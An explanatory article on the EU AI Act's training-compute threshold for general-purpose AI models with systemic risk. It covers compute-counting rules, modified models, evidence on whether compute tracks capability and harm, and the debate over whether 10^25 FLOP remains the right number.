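Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would require providers to report both figures and compare their geometric mean, the square root of their product, with the threshold. If the model-based count were 8 × 10^24 and the hardware count 1.12 × 10^25, the mean would be about 9.5 × 10^24, just under the threshold. A large gap between the two figures would also give the authorities a reason to check the report.

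The European Commission lets a provider estimate training compute by any method, as long as the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. This tolerance doesn't affect whether Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the threshold, but it can matter for a model close to the threshold. A provider that reports 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.1 × 10^25.

For mixture-of-experts models, Erben and colleagues insert only the active parameters into the formula with the factor of six. These models contain many sub-networks, or "experts", and send each token through only a few of them, so the unused experts perform no operations for that token. For example, training a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Using all 400 billion would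 give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, but would include operations that never took place. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. For other designs, its general rule is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which gives the same result as counting active parameters.

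### What goes into the total

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which under Recital 111 includes compute used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in any case all compute that directly changes its parameters. Erben and colleagues would also count compute that changes the parameters, but they would include compute for other work only if that work depends on the particular model being trained.

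| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data are publicly accessible | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | Does not count | Does not count if that model stays fixed |
| Training models that the provider later merges | Counts | Counts, with any shared base model counted once |
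| Training existing models used to start a mixture-of-experts model | Counts | Only the largest one counts |
| Experiments that do not enter the final model | Do not count | Do not count |

Synthetic data are training examples generated by a model. If a provider generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the provider needed them to find the ten. It doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a provider may be unable to distinguish them from other data on the internet. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute for reusable data, whether public or not, though they acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting it.

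When a model is distilled from a stronger one, the provider counts the compute used to train the new model but not the stronger one. Suppose an AI company uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, 10^24 FLOP to have it write answers, and 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on those answers. If the answers remain private, the small model's total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which includes generating the answers but not training the large model. The Commission's consultation draft was stricter. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites that draft in support of counting the models used as teachers.

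Merging combines the parameters of several models into one. If a provider trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP each and merges them, the method in the JRC study gives a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The rules differ more when a provider uses existing models to start a mixture-of-experts model. For ten models trained separately with 10^25 FLOP each, the Commission's wording gives a total of 10^26, while Erben and colleagues would count 10^25. They reason that the combined model mostly reuses abilities the existing models already have, but they admit that a provider could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

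Counting is less straightforward for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers or actions, receives a score for them, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The compute used to change the model clearly counts. The compute used to generate the answers or actions should count too, because they contribute to the model's capabilities and resemble unpublished synthetic data, though the Commission gives no such example. The Commission does exclude compute used to train a separate reward model, which supplies the scores.

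Leaving out the attempts could greatly understate the total. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to work out each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so more than 99% of the computation went into playing. Erben and colleagues would count all of it, because the positions were useful mainly to that program at that stage of its training. The AI Act's threshold would not apply to AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, but developers now train general-purpose models in similar ways. They cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training.

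The total excludes work that does not directly improve the model, such as safety evaluations, adversarial testing and research that only adds to engineers' knowledge. Providers also need not count intermediate results that the chips recalculate to save memory. The hardware formula can include some of this work if it runs on the same chips, so a provider using that method may have to subtract it.

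Erben and colleagues would also let providers skip detailed tracking of small items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for it. For example, the preference-tuning stage of Tülu 405B, an openly documented model built on Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original Llama model. The Commission has no such exemption, but providers can estimate small items roughly within its 30% margin.

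The count continues after release, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's life. If a provider releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains it with another 2 × 10^24, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. The compute used to answer users' questions does not count.

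### The lower line, at 10^23 FLOP

The 10^25 presumption applies only to general-purpose models, which Article 3(63) defines without a numerical threshold. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or make images or video from text. For this lower threshold, providers count only the compute that directly changes the parameters, so the synthetic-data rules do not apply.

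The compute threshold for general-purpose models is based on recital 98, under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated that eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters had used from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP in training. Its consultation paper had proposed a threshold of 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that the smaller models among its original examples, which academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research organisation Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models that met the new threshold and another 126 that might.

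Whether a model is general-purpose depends on the range of tasks it can perform as well as on its training compute. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. The same applies to models that only play chess or forecast the weather. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it turns out to handle a wide range of tasks. The 10^23 threshold is therefore easier to set aside than the 10^25 threshold, where a provider has to persuade the Commission.

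The guidelines' threshold of 10^23 seems not to have changed. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, still describes that threshold, though it gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines. The European Commission's page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the publication date as 18 July 2025.

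### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies take another developer's model and train it further on their own data. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

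For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the whole model on 10 billion tokens of legal documents uses about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the original, and does not become a provider of the model. To exceed a third, it would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently come close to this and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. It chose a relative limit because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

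Modifiers often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it either, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. This substitute can be much stricter than the normal rule. A company that spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP modifying Llama 3.1 405B stays well below a third of that model's known training compute, but it could become a provider if it spent the same amount on a model of the same size whose developer had kept its compute figures secret.

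A modifier that passes the line must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the obligations in Article 55.

The one-third rule seems to leave a gap when the original model is just below the 10^25 threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the indicative criterion. The first company's own model never crossed the threshold, so it appears that neither company has to notify. This can happen only if the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still treat the second company as a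 provider, since the one-third figure is only an indication, or designate the model itself.

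## Does training compute track dangerous capability?

The presumption in Article 51 concerns capability, but the duties attached to it exist to prevent harm. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* connects the two by stating that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". A compute threshold can serve that purpose only if three claims are at least roughly true: more training compute makes models more capable in general, more capable models are better at dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer networks, and models that are better at dangerous tasks cause more harm or are more likely to. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

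### Scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text. Developers measure the errors with a number called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Researchers who trained models of many sizes found that the loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. This pattern is called a scaling law, and its simplest form is:

L = E + A × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. A and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. If b were 0.15, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining removable loss by about 29%. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have a removable loss only 1.4% lower than one trained with 10^25. The formula has no point at which the loss changes abruptly, so lawmakers have to choose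 a legal threshold on other grounds.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, describes the scaling law as a solid empirical trend rather than a strict law. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly reach lower loss.

No one can tell from a low loss which tasks a model can do. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with performance averaged over many tasks, though well enough to help forecast results on existing tests. Compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

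Scores on some tests follow training compute fairly closely. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared models on two tests. The first was GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that can each take a human expert more than half an hour. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing, but above that level accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test, accuracy rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter. Newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute on both tests. The analysis leaves out many of the best models because their compute is unknown.

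### One capability score from many tests

Another weakness of single tests is that a model may have been trained for them. Each test also stops distinguishing between the best models once they answer nearly every question correctly. Researchers therefore combine several tests into one score.

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval (programming). They put the results on a common scale and used principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the four scores that best separates the models. This sum, the first principal component, accounted for 69% of the variation, compared with the roughly 25% expected if results on the four tests were unrelated. A model that is good at one of these tests is therefore usually good at the others, which makes it reasonable to speak of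 general capability.

The resulting formula is short:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each test result counts toward the overall score as a fraction between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 0.99 overall, and its later reasoning model o3-mini scores 3.11. Dropping any one test barely changes the ranking. However, the data are rough, and the researchers call the exercise a proof of concept. For example, DeepSeek's R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering.

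The study contains no compute figures. To link its scores to compute, it relies on a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that such scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The three Llama 3.1 models in the study roughly fit this pattern. Meta trained them on much the same text, so their compute grew roughly in proportion to their parameters. The model with 8 billion parameters scored −1.80, the one with 70 billion scored −0.02 and the one with 405 billion scored 0.52. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11 with less than a fifth of the largest Llama's parameters.

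Other research finds the same pattern within model families. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families because each has versions of different sizes made with nearly the same methods. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Within the families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude.

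Comparing models from different companies and years requires a longer yardstick. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 tests. Google DeepMind funded the work and some of its staff took part. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test, on the same scale:

expected result = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

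Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and α depends on how much the difficulty of the questions varies within the test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get about half the answers right. Because the sets of tests given to different models overlap, the method can compare two models that were never given the same test. It uses no information about compute, so any relationship between the scores and compute is not a product of the method.

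Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A 2026 table by Epoch AI lists it next to estimates of training compute, where there are any. These are some of the entries:

| Model (developer) | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
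| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

OpenAI released GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b in the same month. If the estimates are right, GPT-5 used about 13 times as much training compute. It scores 9 points higher, a large difference that is slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

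The relationship is much weaker across companies and years. Grok 4 may have used more than seven times GPT-5's compute, yet it scores slightly lower. Kimi K2.5 used less than a tenth of GPT-5's compute and scores within two points of it, a difference well inside the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 also scores 22 points above GPT-4, although GPT-4 is over the EU's threshold and it is under. At least eight models in the table used between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and their scores range from 140.8 to 148.2.

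Compute and capability are correlated partly because both have risen over time. Epoch AI's analysis of how tests correlate notes that general capability correlates with both training compute and release date. Over the past decade, developers used more compute each year and also improved their data and methods, so a plot of all models makes some of the effect of those improvements look like an effect of compute. Compute is therefore a good guide when comparing models built by the same methods at about the same time, but a poor one when comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

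### Post-training and the case of GPT-5

The early scaling laws described pre-training, which then took nearly all of the compute and produced most of a model's ability. Developers now get much of the improvement from later stages, especially reinforcement learning.

Later stages of training can add a lot of ability for little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that took about 2% of the original compute. Such gains can be narrow, and small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across many subjects. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) quotes estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If the factor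 were ten, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would perform like an unimproved model trained with 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold.

The clearest case is GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than its predecessor, a first for a GPT model, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still clearly better. It scores 2.65 on the original scale used by Ho and colleagues, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference equal to about a year of progress among the leading models.

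More pre-training compute was still improving models at the old rate when GPT-4.5 was released, but reinforcement learning had become a more efficient way to improve them. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow drew a trend through eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, was on that trend or slightly above it.

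The reversal made no practical difference under the AI Act, because both models are presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is more than six times the threshold, and GPT-4.5 probably used even more. A threshold only has to put models on the correct side, which it can do even if compute ranks them in the wrong order. A wrong ranking would matter for two models on opposite sides of the threshold, as with GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5.

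If developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, part of the problem may shrink, because that compute counts towards the legal total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because scaling laws describe only that stage and fine-tuning usually adds about 1% more compute. A year later Heim, writing with Erben and other colleagues, counted later training as well and treated DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that its share may be growing. Counting later training makes the total more complete, but it doesn't restore the old relationship between compute and capability, because an operation used for reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one used for pre-training.

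### Inference compute

Inference compute, the operations a finished model uses when it answers or acts, poses a harder problem. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, try a task several times and keep the best result, or work for hours with software tools. These methods improve its performance without changing its parameters or training compute.

The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on computer-attack tasks with two limits on how much text it could process and produce. Its time horizon was 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, although its training compute was the same in both tests. Any single capability figure for this model is therefore incomplete without the token limit.

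In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the EU threshold, the 2023 US threshold and the British plans all ignore inference compute. He calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", and suggests that a capability that once needed 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the system makes up the difference with inference. He presents this ratio as a possibility, not a measurement. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a simple correction, which is to use a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute.

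That sum would be a better estimate of capability but an awkward legal trigger. A provider knows its training compute before release, but each user decides how much inference compute to use on a task, and the amount can change from one request to the next. A regulator could assume a standard amount, but would have to revise it whenever inference became cheaper. Inference also needs a capable model. Erben and colleagues think that enough pre-training is a necessary foundation for later techniques, though nobody knows how much is enough. If they are right, training compute can still help identify the models on which heavy inference would be most productive, but it cannot show what those models will then be able to do.

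### From general to dangerous capability

Many abilities are useful for both good and bad purposes. A model that can find flaws in a program for an owner who wants to fix them can also find them for an attacker. This is the main reason to expect dangerous capability to rise with general capability, as it has in computer security.

On Lyptus Research's 291 offensive cyber tasks, GPT-2 (2019) had a time horizon of about 30 seconds, and the best models of early 2026 reached about three hours. Since 2024 the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months. Ho and colleagues estimate that the general progress of leading models over recent years corresponds to a doubling time of around five months. Similar rates are what one would expect if attack skills were mostly a by-product of general ability, but the similarity is only suggestive because the two figures come from different tasks and methods.

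Individual models depart from the trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on building exploits (programs that take advantage of a weakness), into a cyber version of its index. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not release openly, was about seven months ahead of the trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, counts the jumps in cyber capability from Mythos Preview in April 2026 and from GPT-5.5 among the largest it has observed. Seven months is a long time for people who defend networks, and they could not have predicted from a count of training operations which model would bring the jump.

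Models with similar general scores can also have different strengths. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On the software engineering version, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164. These differences are small compared with the 40 points of progress since GPT-4. They would matter to a regulator deciding which of two leading models needs closer testing for a particular danger, but much less to one deciding whether to test both.

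The evidence that compute tracks dangerous capability is more indirect for biology. GPQA Diamond includes advanced biology questions, and results on the test as a whole improve with compute. But answering written questions is different from helping someone to grow, modify or spread a pathogen, which also takes laboratory skill and materials. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that a general score is only as broad as the tests in it, and that coding tests, for example, would be useless for assessing biological capability. The American executive order of 2023 treated biology as an exception to the general relationship between compute and capability, setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, one thousandth of its general threshold.

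None of these evaluations directly tests the relationship between training compute and dangerous capability, since they plot capability against time or against other capabilities. Outsiders can't run that test for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's table gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and there appear to be no reliable public estimates for their successors either. But providers must report their compute estimates to the European Commission when they notify it of a model. The Commission could compare those estimates with the results of safety evaluations to find out how well its own threshold works.

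### From dangerous capability to harm

Whether a model's dangerous capability causes harm depends partly on exposure, meaning how many people can use the model or are affected by it, and what it can reach. A highly capable model available only to a few vetted security teams may do less damage than a weaker one connected to millions of e-mail accounts. The small program that ranks job applicants has no dangerous capability in this section's sense, but it can treat thousands of people unfairly because employers rely on it.

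Exposure tends to rise with capability. Heim and Koessler argue that people use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a fault such as biased output does more damage. This is a reason to watch highly capable models even if nobody misuses them. However, a company can train an expensive model that finds few customers.

The risk a model poses also depends on its safeguards. A provider can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it and close accounts. These measures work best while the provider keeps control of the model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that others can remove the protections once the provider publishes the parameters. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. Two models with the same training compute and test results can therefore pose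 very different risks, depending on how their providers release them.

Harm also depends on how well society has prepared. Erben and colleagues expect some capabilities to become less dangerous as people build defences, partly with the help of AI. In computer security, openly available models usually gain the abilities of the best closed models after a delay. AISI put this delay at four to seven months in August 2026, and regards it as time for defenders to use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a sharp increase in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after the arrival of Claude Mythos, which suggests that defenders are doing this.

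So far, the rise in capability has not produced a visible rise in harm to ordinary users. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026, and found no detectable increase since the launch of Claude Fable 5. This is weak evidence of safety, because three months is a short period, a poll of individuals misses attacks on companies and public services, and surveys cannot detect rare disasters before they happen. But it does show that nobody can infer the amount of harm from a capability score, still less from training compute.

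### Heim and Koessler's case for compute as a filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler acknowledge most of these gaps. They call compute a "crude proxy" for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. They still argue, based on six features of compute, that it is the best available way to decide which models a regulator should look at first.

Training compute tracks risk to some extent, because scaling laws link more compute to more capable models, and more capable models can be put to more dangerous uses. Compute is also easy and cheap to measure, whereas thoroughly evaluating dangerous capabilities requires expert staff, and there is no agreed method.

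Timing is perhaps the strongest argument for a compute trigger. A company can estimate training compute before it starts to train, and knows it before release. Tests can be run only once the model exists, and users can be counted only once people are using it. A regulator that waited for either would learn about a dangerous model only when the danger was already present.

Outsiders can, in principle, verify how much compute a developer used. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it could confirm a declared total without seeing the customer's code or data. Supporters of a compute trigger also think it is hard to avoid, since a developer that uses less compute will normally get a weaker model. They regard better algorithms as gradual technical progress, not evasion.

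Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more. An Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of them. A company that can pay for that can usually pay for safety tests too, while start-ups and university departments mostly stay below the threshold.

Risk estimates, capability tests and measures that adjust compute for better algorithms would all be closer to what lawmakers care about than training compute alone. Heim and Koessler exclude them as a first filter because they are harder to measure or come too late, but would use them at the next stage, on models first identified by their training compute.

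From this they conclude that a threshold should give regulators a view of the most advanced models and make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. Compute may also trigger precautionary protections, provided the law allows their removal if they prove unnecessary. But compute alone should not determine which protections a model ultimately needs. They add that most rules on AI should not depend on compute at all.

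### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against this approach in her essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere summarised the essay for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The company develops language models, so it has an interest in how the law treats them.

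The primer's main argument is that compute is only one source of capability. Developers can also improve a model by removing duplicate or poor training data, fine-tuning it, distilling a stronger model into it, or giving it tools and longer inputs. Some of the greatest advances came from new architectures, such as the 2017 transformer, which underlies today's language models. Researchers have also found tasks on which models get worse with more compute.

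As evidence, Cohere points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. These comparisons use parameter counts, though, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. They therefore support the objection less directly than the ECI figures, which pair capability with estimated compute.

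Another argument is that risk depends not only on capability but also on the training data, where people use the model and what the developer did to make it safe. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those in other fields, such as low birth weight in medicine or the distance between aircraft and obstacles near airports, where it sees a clear and direct relationship between what is measured and the harm.

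Cohere also warns that developers might aim to stay below a compute threshold instead of making models safer, that regulators might burden large models that are no more dangerous than small ones, and that safety staff might neglect present harms for speculative ones. It added in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds. That was already doubtful for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used twice that much compute, and Llama 3.1 405B, released the same month, used nearly four times the threshold.

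Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raises some relevant problems but misdescribes both the existing laws and the purpose of thresholds in them. Much of the dispute depends on that purpose, because Hooker's objections would be decisive if compute were supposed to measure danger.

### Which objections survive in the AI Act

A compute threshold used as a filter may select some harmless models, as long as someone examines them afterwards. The objection that compute isn't risk is then much weaker, because the examination should find differences in data, safeguards and use. The complaint about present harms is also weaker against the AI Act than against a law that relied on compute alone, because the Act also covers recruitment, credit and policing through intended use. Those duties begin only in December 2027, however.

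The Act's compute threshold does more than start an examination, however, because it also triggers a protective measure. Some of the duties in Article 55 fit the idea of a filter well. Model evaluations and reports of serious incidents produce information that a regulator lacks, and the duty to mitigate risks depends on what the provider finds. But the cybersecurity duty requires the provider to protect the model adequately from the start, even if later tests show that a thief could do little with it. Requiring protection first makes sense because nobody can take back a stolen copy.

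By Heim and Koessler's own standard, a compute threshold is acceptable if providers can later be released from the obligations it triggers. The Act allows this only in part, because the exception in Article 52(2) leaves the burden of proof with the provider. Hooker's objection about disproportionate scrutiny therefore still applies to developers whose high-compute models turn out to be mediocre. The remedy would be to make release easier for models that score poorly on capability tests, while keeping compute as the initial trigger.

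Her objection that capability has other sources still holds, and it is stronger here because it concerns models that the filter misses. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, but a model below the threshold gets no Article 55 evaluation unless someone notices it. Post-training and inference have both made such misses more likely since 2023. A missed evaluation is also worse than an unnecessary one, because it leaves the public exposed to a capability that nobody was obliged to look for, while an unnecessary one burdens a company that could afford 10^25 operations.

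## Is 10^25 still the right number?

The AI Act's compute threshold has not changed since negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. Developers have since greatly increased the compute used in their largest training runs, so more and more models exceed 10^25 FLOP. They have also found ways to get more capability out of each operation, so a model below the threshold can now do things that only a model above it could do in 2023. Larger training runs are a reason to raise the threshold and better methods are a reason to lower it, and which should count for more depends on what the threshold is for.

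### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find better architectures, data or training procedures. Estimates of how fast it improves vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given quality of text prediction halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold improvement each year. The confidence interval of five to fourteen months corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. Because the estimate is based on text prediction, it misses much of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning.

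Epoch AI gave a higher estimate in December 2025, that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Its range ran from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall in the compute later developers need to match what a leading model has already done. These developers can copy the leader's published methods or train on its model's outputs, so they may improve faster than the leaders do.

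If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 takes this much three years later:

C = 10^25 / g^3

| Improvement per year | Compute needed in December 2026 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 10^25 FLOP | none |
| 3 (Ho and others, 2024) | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 27 times |
| 6 (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 216 times |
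| 16 (low end of the MIRI estimate) | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 4,096 times |
| 60 (high end of the MIRI estimate) | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 216,000 times |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could now match a 10^25 FLOP model of late 2023 with little more than the 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP or so that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the same capability would take less than 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose.

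The last row shows the danger of compounding a high rate over several years. A single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs 4.6 × 10^19 operations in less than two days, and nobody has shown that one chip can train a model with GPT-4's range of abilities in that time. The higher rates may describe how quickly an efficient follower overtakes a less efficient leader, but they can't have held for three years at this level of capability.

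Erben and colleagues point out that better estimates of efficiency at the scale of leading models would require experiments that hardly anyone can afford. They raise the possibility that authorities could pay for some of these as ablation studies, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time and retrain the model. They also note that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so a smooth yearly rate is a poor basis for automatically adjusting a legal threshold.

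### The largest developers gain too

Lowering the threshold by a factor of three or six each year would be too simple, for reasons Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better methods let more developers afford a given capability (the access effect), but they also let developers who already had that capability reach more advanced ones (the performance effect).

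Suppose one company can afford a training run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP and another can afford 4 × 10^26. If training efficiency triples, their models will perform as if they had used 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP under the old methods. The smaller company can now reach a capability that used to require more compute than the EU's threshold. But the larger company still has a hundred times as much compute, so it will normally be the first to discover what models at the new highest level can do, including anything dangerous.

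On this argument, a threshold near the top of the range gives regulators an early view of new capabilities, and they don't have to lower it over time to keep that view. The threshold does not stop those capabilities from spreading. A capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP would be achievable with 10^25 after about 25 months if efficiency triples each year, or after about 15 months if it increases sixfold each year. Regulators could use that time to study the danger and prepare for it.

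The argument assumes that better methods reach everyone at about the same time. A smaller developer that finds one and keeps it secret could pull ahead of a company with more chips. Developers also differ in how well they use what they have, as the comparison between GPT-5 and Grok 4 suggests.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the best-known model to show how much capability fits below the threshold. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula that multiplies active parameters and tokens by six, its pre-training took

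6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a third of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, took more than eleven times as much.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 answered 59% of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, compared with 51% for Llama 3.1 405B, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 65% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, V3 scored 90%, Llama about 74% and GPT-4o about 75%. If Llama 3.1 405B had high-impact capabilities in late 2024, V3 almost certainly had them too, but the law presumed them only for Llama.

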